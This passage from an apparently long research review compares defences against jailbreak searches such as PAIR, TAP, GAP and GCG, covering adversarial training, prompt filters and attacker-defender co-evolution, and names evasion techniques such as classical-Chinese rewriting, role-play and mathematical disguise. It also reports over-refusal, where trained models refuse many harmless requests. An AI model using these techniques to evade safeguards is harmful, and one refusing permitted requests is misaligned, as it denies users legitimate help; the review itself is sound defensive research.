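| *MixAT*, Qwen2.5 32B | 70.0% → 12.5% (0.82) | 97.5% → 65.0% (0.33) | 87.5% → 40.0% (0.54) |

CAT cut PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 8B by more than half in one of the two studies but didn't reduce it in the other. PAIR was much stronger in the second study even before training, at 67.5% against 30%. A stronger search reduces the measured effect of the same protection, but not by enough to explain this result. Under the null model, the fall from 30% to 13% would mean that training cut the chance of success per attempt by about 61%. The same cut would have brought 67.5% down to about 35%, but the measured rate after training was 70%. The training also differed, since Hu and colleagues removed limits on the loss and found that this improved robustness.

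Chance probably plays a large part too. *MixAT* reports three PAIR runs against the same CAT-trained Zephyr, with ASRs of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%. TAP varied less, between 27.5% and 47.5%. With 240 requests instead of 40, the relative reductions were 0.77 for PAIR and 0.56 for TAP. A single PAIR result on 40 requests is therefore weak evidence either way.

LAT gave more even protection on Llama 3 8B. *MixAT* reports relative reductions of 1.00 for GCG, 0.79 for TAP and 0.70 for PAIR on the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. When the *MixAT* researchers retrained it with the public code, the reductions were 0.63, 0.58 and 0.44. On Zephyr, however, one version of LAT left TAP's success rate unchanged at 85%.

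Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B without perturbations to refuse plain harmful requests. This cut GCG's ASR from 19.7% to 3.9% but raised PAIR's from 8.9% to 14.3%. When they added perturbations to the embeddings and deeper layers, GCG's ASR fell to 0.9% and PAIR's to 3.3%. Errors by their judge may explain the rise in PAIR's success. If the rise is real, ordinary refusal training made the model more vulnerable to PAIR while making it much less vulnerable to GCG.

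The gap between GCG and PAIR has narrowed since R2D2. It was 0.82 in the original HarmBench results, but in 2026 Fu and Wang found a gap of about zero for CAT, and Hu and colleagues found gaps of 0.33 and 0.21. The evidence on TAP is weaker because neither 2026 study tested it and the 2025 results range from no protection to a reduction of about half.

A model that has become more resistant to PAIR can still be vulnerable to other readable prompts. Hu and colleagues tested an attack called inpainting, which uses a diffusion language model, a type that can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, it generates prompts that could plausibly have led to it. On Llama 3 8B, inpainting succeeded on 98% of goals before training, 88% after CAT and 94% after LAT. Training on a wider range of attacks may help close this gap.

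### The cost in refusals

Continuous training has often made models refuse many more harmless requests. In *MixAT*, CAT cut compliance with XSTest's 250 harmless requests from 98–99% to 42–52%, depending on the model. Hu and colleagues report that compliance fell from 66% to 46% on Llama 3 8B and from 75% to 54% on Qwen2.5 14B. Their figures before training are much lower than those in *MixAT* for the same two models, so the levels aren't comparable, but compliance fell by at least 20 percentage points in both studies.

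Refusing more harmless requests doesn't necessarily protect a model against attacks that rewrite the prompt. In *MixAT*, CAT halved Llama 3 8B's compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest but didn't reduce the success of PAIR or TAP. Training on PAP prompts protected the model much better against both searches, and it still complied with 84% of the harmless requests. The released LAT model complied with 64%, and the retrained one with 84%.

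Measured over-refusal also depends on which harmless requests the test uses, and an easy test can miss most of it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their LAT version of Llama 3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones. In *MixAT*, the released model complied with all 40 simple harmless requests phrased like HarmBench's, but refused more than a third of the harmless requests in XSTest.

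Refusing ordinary instructions would lower Fu and Wang's usefulness score, though they didn't measure over-refusal directly. The score fell on every model, and on Mistral-7B it fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, so some of the low ASRs may come from models that had become worse at answering anything. Their results for ER-CAT on Vicuna-7B are consistent with this. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT raised the usefulness score from 36.7% to 65.1%, but it also raised PAIR's ASR from 7.8% to 16.0%, while GCG's rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%.

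## Do examples from one search protect against another?

Training R2D2 on GCG prompts did little to protect it against TAP, but those two attacks produce very different prompts. TAP and GAP are much more similar, differing mainly in GAP's shared memory. If examples from one search protect against any other search, they should do so between TAP and GAP.

### Training a filter on TAP or GAP

Schwartz and colleagues tested whether examples from one search protect against another using Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens prompts before they reach a model. They trained one copy on TAP prompts and another on GAP prompts, then measured how many attack prompts each copy caught. One of the attacks, GPTFuzzer, mutates existing jailbreaks with an evolutionary algorithm. The numbers in brackets are relative reductions in the share of prompts that the filter missed.

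| Filter | TAP | GAP | GPTFuzzer | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Prompt Guard | 22% | 16% | 100% | 99% |
| After training on TAP | 60% (0.49) | 52% (0.43) | 88% | 94% |
| After training on GAP | 66% (0.56) | 70% (0.64) | 100% | 100% |

Each filter did nearly as well against the other search as against its own. The prompts came from 50 harmful requests, so results on TAP and GAP prompts differ by four prompts for the first trained filter and two for the second. Even the difference between the two filters on GAP prompts, 52% against 70%, is only nine prompts and could be chance.

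Filters that had trained on neither search caught TAP and GAP prompts at the same rates. Llama Guard caught 58% of each, its successor 64%, and a filter that looks for improbable text 2%. The two kinds of prompt probably have similar features, so a classifier that learns to catch TAP prompts will usually catch GAP prompts too, which may explain why transfer was nearly complete.

Training on TAP also lowered the filter's detection of GPTFuzzer prompts from 100% to 88%, and slightly lowered its detection of GCG prompts. The filter trained on GAP kept its protection against both.

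These results are also hard to interpret without false positive rates. After training on GAP, the share of harmless prompts that Prompt Guard flagged fell from 95.0% to 6.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, but rose from 43.6% to 56.1% on an OpenAI moderation test set. Schwartz and colleagues give no false positive rates for the filter trained on TAP, so some of its gain could come from flagging more prompts of all kinds, including harmless ones.

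The original filter is also an odd baseline. On Schwartz and colleagues' dataset, it flagged 96% of the harmless prompts but only 65% of the harmful ones, which GAP had rewritten. In the table above, it caught only 16% of GAP prompts, so either the two sets of prompts differ greatly or they were scored differently. The relative reductions are therefore approximate.

After training on GAP, the filter caught 86% of the GAP prompts in that dataset, compared with 70% in the table. Detection apparently fell more when the harmful requests changed but the search stayed the same than when the search switched from GAP to TAP.

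The filter may have learned to separate its training prompts by style without learning much about harm, because GAP had rewritten the harmful half but not the harmless half. If so, it would catch TAP prompts, which share the style, but would also flag harmless prompts written the same way. Testing the filter on harmless prompts rewritten by GAP would settle this.

### One example and a thousand imitations

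Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how few examples a defence needs. They studied six attack strategies, including PAIR and Crescendo, and assumed that a developer had seen one successful example of each. For each strategy, a language model then made 1,000 attempts to write imitations of the example with other harmful goals, a step they call proliferation. They trained Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it refused about as often as before.

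When the same strategies were used for new goals, their attack success rate (ASR) fell by 99.6%. Peng and colleagues also altered each strategy, for example by encoding the messages in Crescendo, and the ASR of these variants fell by 93.6%. The share of the original ASR that remained was therefore 16 times as large for the variants (6.4% versus 0.4%). These figures are averages over six strategies and three target models, so protection against PAIR or Crescendo alone could be much weaker.

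Most of the benefit came from proliferation. The average ASR over both kinds of test was about 1.3% with the full set of imitations, compared with 12% when the single examples were merely repeated. A different defence, a set of text-matching rules, also cut the original strategies' success more than fifteenfold after one example, but lost much more of its effect on the altered variants.

Peng and colleagues trained the filter on all six strategies together, so they tested it on altered variants of those strategies but never on a strategy it had no example of. Their result shows that one example of a strategy can protect against that strategy and its near variants, but not that examples from PAIR would have stopped Crescendo.

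Refusals of ordinary user prompts barely rose, but the test may understate the increase because its prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the harmless training prompts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may partly have adapted to that dataset. They also warn that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it.

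### New techniques in production

The security company Sangfor has since tried a similar approach on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor retrained a filter six times, each time in response to a threat the filter had missed. Each round starts from at least 30 examples, which language models use to generate about 4,000 training samples. The new version is ready within 16 to 24 hours.

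Three of the six threats were jailbreak techniques: rewriting requests in classical Chinese, role-play, and disguising requests as mathematics. The other three were new kinds of harmful content. Each round added one threat, so the results can be read as a transfer matrix, which shows how adding each threat affected the filter's scores on the others. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

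| Training so far | Classical Chinese | Role-play | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 72.7 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| Plus classical Chinese | 96.7 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| Plus three kinds of harmful content | 95.2 | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| Plus role-play | 96.4 | 98.4 | 68.7 |
| Plus mathematics | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

Training on classical Chinese examples raised the score against an independent attack that uses the same technique from 74.8 to 94.0. It barely improved protection against the other two techniques. After five rounds, the score for mathematics had risen only from 58.0 to 68.7, but one round of training on mathematics examples then raised it to 97.0.

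The original filter already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Training on role-play barely changed detection, at 97.7%, but cut false positives to 1.7%. The main benefit that failed to carry over from training on classical Chinese was therefore the ability to let harmless role-play through.

Ming and colleagues avoided two possible weaknesses of the Prompt Guard experiment. They rewrote both harmful and harmless requests in each new style, so the filter couldn't classify a request by style alone. They also retrained on all the data they had kept from earlier rounds, which is probably why the filter kept its earlier protection, unlike Prompt Guard, which lost protection against GPTFuzzer. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without escalating them to staff. The exception was an attack in languages with little text online,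 in which the models that generate the training data were weak.

Sangfor's filter still depended on someone noticing each new technique. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed jailbreak detector gets worse as attacks change, but that regularly retraining it on its own labels keeps it up to date. This works because the attacks change slowly. A completely new technique could be harder to handle, since a detector that misses it would label it harmless and then be trained on that mistake.

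Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to detect attacks unlike any already known. Their two monitors compare the target model's internal representations of recent prompts with those from each known attack, and raise an alarm if none fits. One detected 46% of unseen attacks and the other 65%. With either monitor added to an existing filter, the system escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

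The 46% monitor averages over ten prompts and requires three consecutive warnings, so prompts from an earlier attack can influence it until 12 new ones have arrived. That may be too slow for an efficient search such as GAP, which averaged only 7 to 11 queries per goal in Schwartz and colleagues' tests.

### Training on plain requests alone

*AttentionSwitch*, the defence that rescales attention heads, seems to need no jailbreak examples. It rejected just over 96% of attacks on average, whether its harmful examples were all plain requests or came from three kinds of attack. It needed only 15 harmful examples and 15 harmless requests. But six of the nine attacks in that average optimise tokens with gradients, as GCG does. Only PAIR uses an attacker model, and the test included no tree, graph or conversational search.

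*AttentionSwitch* also reports results for each attack separately. The table shows the average share of prompts that five models failed to reject, with relative reductions in brackets.

| Harmful examples in training | GCG | Human-written | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.5% | 42.8% | 51.1% |
| Plain requests only | 4.4% (0.85) | 5.6% (0.87) | 6.2% (0.88) |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 2.5% (0.92) | 1.1% (0.97) | 1.5% (0.97) |
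| GCG only | 1.9% (0.94) | 6.3% (0.85) | 7.7% (0.85) |

Training on GCG alone protected somewhat better against GCG than against PAIR, but the gap was only 0.09, compared with 0.82 for R2D2. Human-written jailbreaks were the best single source of training examples overall, and protected against PAIR as well as against other human-written prompts.

However, these attack prompts were not adapted to the defence. In a separate test, the researchers ran GCG and PAIR afresh against models using the version of the defence trained on plain requests. Each cell gives the share of attacks not rejected, first without the defence and then with it.

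| Model | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% → 1.7% (0.82) | 28.5% → 21.7% (0.24) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 41.7% → 28.5% (0.32) | 62.1% → 27.7% (0.55) |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 64.7% → 12.3% (0.81) | 69.8% → 24.7% (0.65) |
| Vicuna 13B | 28.1% → 9.8% (0.65) | 52.8% → 7.7% (0.85) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.5% → 3.0% (0.65) | 42.1% → 10.6% (0.75) |
| Average | 30.5% → 11.1% (0.64) | 51.1% → 18.5% (0.64) |

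The average reductions are identical, but the individual models differ widely. On Llama 3.1, the defence stopped most GCG attacks but had little effect on PAIR, with a reduction of only 0.24. On DeepSeek, it worked better against PAIR than against GCG. Tests with fixed prompts had not revealed the weakness on Llama 3.1, because in those tests the same defence cut PAIR's success from 28.5% to 1.7%, a reduction of 0.94.

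The Llama result resembles one from Sheshadri and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 8B to refuse plain harmful requests. That training greatly reduced GCG's success but not PAIR's. However, two related models aren't enough to establish a pattern, and the defences work differently.

Training on fifteen plain requests can protect this well partly because the models could already refuse. Without the defence they rejected 71% of the attacks on average, and AttentionSwitch trained on refusals the models had written, so it mostly strengthened existing behaviour. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) builds a jailbreak detector, also trained without jailbreaks, on the related idea that the internal pattern a model forms when it refuses a plain request persists under attack.

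Full fine-tuning on 15 harmful prompts of three kinds and 15 harmless ones raised average rejection to 96.1%, almost the same as AttentionSwitch. But the fine-tuned models gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary instructions and refused 82% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

### Filters and trained refusal

Much of this evidence comes from filters, and it may not apply to a model's own training. A filter only has to classify text. Its developer can retrain it overnight without affecting how the model answers, then adjust its threshold. A filter can also learn from imitation Crescendo dialogues in which another model wrote both sides, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Safety training, by contrast, changes the target model's replies, which changes the course of any search that learns from them.

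An attacker facing both defences has to beat both. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which presents another detector built without jailbreak examples, combines them as

evasion ASR = ASR × (1 − detection rate)

If GAP succeeds on 96% of goals and a filter catches 70% of its prompts, the attack's success rate falls to 0.96 × 0.30, or 29%. This calculation is valid only if the prompts that get past the filter are as likely to jailbreak the model as those it blocks. A search that used the filter's decisions as feedback would look for prompts that beat both defences, and could succeed more than 29% of the time. The Prompt Guard results don't cover that case, because they measure detection of finished prompts.

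Filters can also have different weaknesses from the safeguards around them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares a genetic search with a search driven by a language model. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per goal and got past a guard model in 3% of attempts. The language-model search tried only 24 but succeeded in 19%. Against the other safeguards, the genetic search did better, succeeding in around 74% of attempts compared with around 22% for the language-model search. A developer who tested only with the genetic search would conclude that the guard model was by far the best safeguard, but it was barely better than the rest against the language-model search.

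There is less direct evidence on trained refusal. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to give the PAIR version of a harmful request the same refusal as the plain version. It uses 100 requests for training and 100 others, also in PAIR form, for testing, so it measures whether protection carries over to new requests, not to another search. The closest result on transfer between searches is still from *MixAT*, where training on PAP's persuasive rewrites also protected three of four models against TAP and PAIR.

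### When one source is enough

Examples from one search seem to protect against another when both produce similar text. A developer who has trained a filter on GAP prompts would probably gain little from adding TAP prompts and more from varying the harmful requests. A technique that changes the form of the request, such as writing it in classical Chinese or disguising it as mathematics, needs its own examples, though one or a few dozen may be enough if a language model can produce good imitations.

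Before retraining, a developer can guess which case applies by running prompts from both searches through several existing filters. Similar detection rates, like those for TAP and GAP, suggest that the prompts are alike. If the rates differ widely, as when Prompt Guard detected 100% of GPTFuzzer prompts and 22% of TAP prompts, training on examples from one search may not protect against the other.

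When the defence is a model's own refusals rather than a filter, similarity between two searches' prompts is weaker evidence that training on one protects against the other, because a search can use the model's replies to find what training missed. None of these studies trained the same model separately on PAIR, TAP and GAP prompts and then ran new searches with all three methods against each version. So far, the near-complete transfer between TAP and GAP has been shown only for one small filter and 50 harmful requests.

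## Does training on varied attacks even out the protection?

A training set built from one search contains only the kinds of prompt that search produces. Co-evolution aims for a wider range by alternately training an attacker model, which rewrites harmful requests, and a defender model, which answers them. Whenever the defender learns to refuse one kind of attack, the attacker gains by finding another. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which presents one such method, this pressure forces the defender to generalise beyond the attacks it trained on. If so, protection should also be more even across held-out searches such as PAIR and TAP.

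### An attacker and a defender in competition

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used a single model in both roles and called their method Self-RedTeam. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, used two separate models, because they think that opposing goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions. They first fine-tuned the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, since an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. The rewards in MAGIC are

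R_D = R_harm + R_refusal

R_A = −R_D + R_format

where D is the defender and A the attacker. R_harm is positive if the defender's answer is safe and negative if it is harmful. R_refusal is positive if the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and negative otherwise. R_format only keeps the attacker to a required layout. Half of the starting requests are harmless, so the attacker can also gain by making a harmless request look suspicious enough to be refused. A defender that refused everything would give up reward on half of the requests.

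In theory, this contest could produce perfectly even protection. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for an equilibrium in which the defender responds optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Both proofs rely on refusals never earning a negative reward, so an optimal defender never has to give a harmful answer. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and the proofs don't show how the remaining failures would be spread across searches.

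### Collapse and forgetting

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, describe two ways in which co-evolution can go wrong. In strategy collapse, the attacker settles on a few strategies that work, so the defender trains on a narrow range of attacks after all. Their condition for collapse is

H(p) ÷ log |B| < τ

where B is a fixed set of strategies, |B| is the number of strategies in it, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. H(p) = −Σ p_b log p_b is the entropy of the attacks, with p_b the share that use strategy b. The ratio is 1 if the attacks are spread evenly over all strategies and 0 if they all use the same one. With 120 strategies, an attacker that used only 12 of them, equally often, would score 0.52.

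In adversarial forgetting, the defender loses its resistance to earlier attacks as the attacker moves on. The condition is

F(t₀, t) = average of [ASR_t(x) − ASR_t₀(x)] > δ

where the average covers the attacks x that worked at training step t₀, ASR_t(x) is the chance that x works at a later step t, and δ is a tolerance. This is a demanding definition. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time at t₀, 5% once the defender has learned to refuse it, and 60% at the end of training. The defender has clearly forgotten something, but F is −0.20 because the attack still works less often than it did at t₀.

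Liu and colleagues found severe collapse when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% when they trained the defender too. The evidence of collapse in MAGIC is less clear. Late in training, MAGIC's attacker used 46% of DACE's 120 strategies and DACE's attacker used 88%, but their entropy ratios were almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.72. DACE's attacker used most of its strategies rarely.

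### Grid, coverage reward and replay

DACE builds on MAGIC. Its set of strategies is a grid of 12 risk categories, such as privacy and hate, by 10 styles, such as slang, role play and hypotheticals. The attacker names one of the 120 cells with each prompt, and it earns more for cells with few successful attacks in an archive:

coverage reward = max(0, gain ÷ largest possible gain)

The gain is how much the new attack raises the archive's entropy. Dividing it by the largest possible gain stops the reward from shrinking as the archive grows. If there were only three cells, holding six, three and one attacks, a new attack would earn 1 in the emptiest cell, 0.19 in the middle cell and 0 in the fullest. An attack that fails earns only half the coverage reward.

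An attacker could cheat by labeling a prompt with a rare combination of risk and style but writing a different kind of prompt. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier label 4,000 prompts at each of three points in training. Its labels matched the attacker's on both risk and style for 94% to 96% of the prompts.

To limit forgetting, DACE retrains the defender on old attacks that still seem dangerous. It estimates the threat from each archived attack as

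threat = (1 + s) ÷ (2 + s + f)

where s counts its successes and f its failures. A new entry has one success and a threat of 0.67. Two failed replays would lower this to 0.40, and DACE removes attacks that fall below 0.45. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, because results against an earlier defender become less informative. DACE then draws a random value for each attack from a distribution around its estimate, which is wider for attacks with few trials, and replays the 32 attacks with the highest values. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives uncertain attacks an occasional retest. The 32 old attacks join 64 new ones in each training batch.

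### Results on held-out searches

Yu and colleagues tested DACE with five searches that it had not trained against, using 320 HarmBench goals and GPT-4o as the judge. One, AutoDAN-Turbo, builds a library of strategies and reuses them on later goals. The table gives ASRs before and after training, with relative reductions in brackets.

| Search | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
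| GCG | 43.90% → 10.31% (0.77) | 44.69% → 7.50% (0.83) | 20.63% → 2.19% (0.89) |
| PAIR | 44.38% → 17.81% (0.60) | 31.88% → 12.50% (0.61) | 37.19% → 7.19% (0.81) |
| AutoDAN | 47.81% → 22.18% (0.54) | 42.19% → 16.25% (0.61) | 34.69% → 7.19% (0.79) |
| TAP | 63.75% → 33.43% (0.48) | 49.69% → 25.63% (0.48) | 45.93% → 10.00% (0.78) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.00% → 42.81% (0.43) | 79.06% → 22.81% (0.71) | 59.69% → 22.81% (0.62) |

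The searches rank in the same order on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1, with the most protection against GCG and the least against AutoDAN-Turbo. But the gap in protection between GCG and TAP is 0.29 on Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.11 on Llama 3.1. The order is different on Qwen2.5-14B, where protection was second highest against AutoDAN-Turbo.

Some of the unevenness comes from the different starting points. Under the null model, PAIR needs 3.0 times as many attempts to reach the same success rate after Qwen2.5-7B is trained, and TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo need 2.5 times as many, so the protection against these three attacks is nearly even. GCG is an outlier, needing 5.3 times as many. However, Yu and colleagues optimised GCG's suffixes on another model, so unlike PAIR and TAP, GCG couldn't adapt to the defender, and its figure may exaggerate the protection.

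Yu and colleagues also ran only the DACE models and took every other figure, including the "before" figures, from the earlier MAGIC paper. As a check, they retrained MAGIC, and its results on 11 benchmark measures were within 0.75 percentage points of the published ones. But those measures use fixed prompts. The searches are likely to vary more, and they were run only once.

### More protection, but not more even

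The table compares DACE with the earlier methods to show whether a more varied attacker narrowed the gaps. It gives relative reductions, calculated from the same tests, and the difference between the largest and smallest.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
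| Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DACE | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DACE | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MAGIC | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DACE | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

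DACE protected better than MAGIC against every search on every model, but its protection was more even only on Qwen2.5-7B. On the other two models, the range of reductions was slightly wider. DACE raised the lowest reduction on all three models, from 0.27 to 0.43, 0.31 to 0.48 and 0.35 to 0.62. This matters more than evenness to a developer whose users can pick the best search. The most successful search still jailbroke the three DACE models on 43%, 26% and 23% of goals.

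The training method also affected which search the model was least protected against. On Llama, MAGIC protected least against GCG and most against AutoDAN-Turbo, the opposite of DACE. In Liu and colleagues' own tests of Self-RedTeam, the pattern also varied between models. On Qwen2.5-3B, the relative reduction was 0.50 for PAIR and 0.13 for AutoDAN, but on Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.39 for both.

DACE's defender also seems to resist its own attacker especially well. Yu and colleagues had several attackers rewrite 600 harmful requests once each. Against four models that had not trained with DACE's attacker, it succeeded 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. Against DACE's defender, DACE's attacker succeeded 5.3% of the time and the untrained one 10.3%. Yu and colleagues rightly take the 5.3% figure as evidence of a strong defence, but if the protection were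 even, DACE's attacker should still have succeeded more often than the untrained one.

### Conversations and refusals

DACE trains only on single prompts, unlike defences that train on whole conversations. Yu and colleagues also tested it against X-Teaming, a conversational search that tries ten strategies per goal and counts the goal as a success if any of them works. On Qwen2.5-7B, DACE reduced the ASR from 94.9% to 79.1%, a relative reduction of only 17%. The share of individual strategies that worked fell from 50.7% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 26%, so the any-of-ten rule understates the improvement. X-Teaming succeeded on 85.4% of goals after MAGIC training and 89.9% after Self-RedTeam training. With 158 goals, the difference between DACE and MAGIC is about ten goals and could be due to chance.

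Over-refusal rose much less than it did with continuous adversarial training. The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Before | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.6% | 92.4% | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.8% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 89.4% |

DACE also answered at least 96% of harmless requests that an earlier model had rewritten to look like jailbreaks. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, latent adversarial training cut compliance with XSTest's harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%, whereas compliance was 94.8% after Self-RedTeam training. The reward for answering disguised harmless requests is a likely reason for the high compliance, since the defender can't earn it by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

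### Recombining known techniques

Many new jailbreaks may be new combinations of familiar techniques. If so, a developer could prepare for unseen attacks by training on many combinations. Wen and colleagues saw MAGIC's attacker start combining strategies, such as role play and translation, during training. DACE's coverage reward doesn't directly encourage such combinations, because each attack belongs to a single style and a blend of two styles earns no more coverage than either would alone.

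*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses recombined attacks on a larger scale. Its attacks come from three sources: JailbreakSkill, which stores known attacks as reusable modules, then refines and combines them; DARWIN, which discovers, alters and combines strategies; and MAGIC's attacker. In each round, ReSI attacks the current model with all three and tries several ways of training on the successful attacks. It then keeps the safest resulting model, excluding any whose compliance with harmless requests or ability to follow instructions has fallen by more than three percentage points.

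The table compares results on WildJailbreak, whose training requests supplied the goals for these attacks, with results on X-Teaming, which ReSI did not use in training. Relative reductions are in brackets.

| Model | WildJailbreak, ReSI | X-Teaming, ReSI | X-Teaming, MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.05% → 0.45% (0.96) | 80.50% → 16.98% (0.79) | 80.50% → 16.98% (0.79) |
| Ministral 3 14B | 85.15% → 2.60% (0.97) | 100% → 27.67% (0.72) | 100% → 78.62% (0.21) |
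| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.15% → 0.70% (0.98) | 98.74% → 37.74% (0.62) | 98.74% → 97.48% (0.01) |
| Safin-1 | 2.10% → 0.35% (0.83) | 64.78% → 43.40% (0.33) | Not tested |

On every model, ReSI protected better against familiar attacks than against X-Teaming. Its reductions on X-Teaming were still much larger than DACE's 0.17, but the models, judges and attack settings differed. Compliance with XSTest's harmless requests rose or fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, but Zheng and colleagues used some of those requests to choose the models, so this isn't an independent test.

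It is hard to tell how much recombination contributed. Safin-1, which improved least on X-Teaming, trained only on WildJailbreak's existing prompts, while the other three models also trained on generated attacks. But Safin-1 was also the hardest to jailbreak at the start, and its training framework didn't support reinforcement learning. MAGIC's attacker also combines techniques, yet training with it matched ReSI on Qwen and did almost nothing on DeepSeek. ReSI doesn't include a direct test, which would train one model on separate techniques and another on combinations of them, then attack both with combinations neither had seen.

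### Variety, amount of data or strength of the attacker

DACE's attacker finds more strategies than MAGIC's, but it is also much stronger. On the four models that neither had trained against, DACE's attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time at the end of training, while MAGIC's succeeded 14.3% of the time, down from 43.9% halfway through. Comparing the two methods therefore can't separate the effects of variety and strength.

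Yu and colleagues provide more useful evidence with ablations that removed parts of DACE. They tested on fixed WildJailbreak prompts, so the results measure overall protection, not how even it is across searches. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, and every version kept the strategy grid.

| | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Without coverage reward | 19.3% | 15.0% |
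| With coverage reward | 16.0% | 6.8% |

The grid alone barely changed the ASR, which was 19.8% for MAGIC without the grid. Separately, the coverage reward lowered the ASR by 3.3 percentage points and replay lowered it by 4.3, but together they lowered it by 12.5. Yu and colleagues attribute the largest share of DACE's improvement, 8.2 points, to the coverage reward, but they acknowledge that the shares depend on the order in which the parts are added. Replay accounts for 9.2 points if it is added last.

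Each part also worked as Yu and colleagues intended. Without the coverage reward, successful attacks filled only 35% of the grid, compared with all of it in the full system. Without replay, attacks from a third of the way through training worked 24.5% of the time on the final defender, compared with 7.3% in the full system. This suggests that replay helps the defender keep resisting old attacks, but measuring F would also require the success rates of the same attacks when they were new.

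The coverage reward changes which attacks the defender sees without adding any, so the amount of data can't explain the fall from 15.0% to 6.8%. The effect of replay is harder to interpret because replay adds 32 prompts to each batch of 64. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, training against a changing attacker gave an ASR of 27.2% on WildJailbreak, compared with 51.4% after training on fixed attacks, but it also used about 50% more training samples.

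Variety isn't enough by itself. When Yu and colleagues skipped the attacker's initial fine-tuning, successful attacks still filled 95% of the grid, but the defender was much weaker, with an attack success rate of 30.1%, worse than MAGIC's. The attacker was also weaker, succeeding 52.7% of the time on the four other models instead of 67.7%. These results come from a single training run.

Wen and colleagues' ablations of MAGIC seem to support the opposite conclusion. They also used Qwen2.5-7B, and their "disguised" requests are harmless ones rewritten to look like jailbreaks.

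| Attacker during training | WildJailbreak ASR | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| None, plain requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Trained beforehand, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary model without attack training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

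Full MAGIC had the highest ASR of the trained versions, but it refused the fewest disguised harmless requests. The model trained only on plain requests refused half of these disguised harmless requests, so it had apparently learned to reject anything that looked like a jailbreak. A capable attacker may therefore help mainly by teaching the defender to distinguish harmful requests from those that only look suspicious. But the full version's attacker may not have been the strongest, because Yu and colleagues found that MAGIC's attacker became much stronger without its initial fine-tuning (47.3%) than with it (14.3%).

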